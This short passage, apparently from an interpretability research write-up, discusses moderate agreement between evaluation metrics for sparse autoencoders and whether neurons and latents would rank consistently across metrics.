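Metrics agreed only moderately even on the clearly different SAEs. They might agree more when comparing neurons with latents, which differ more than two SAE designs do, but it would still be quite normal for neurons to score better than latents on one metric and worse on another.
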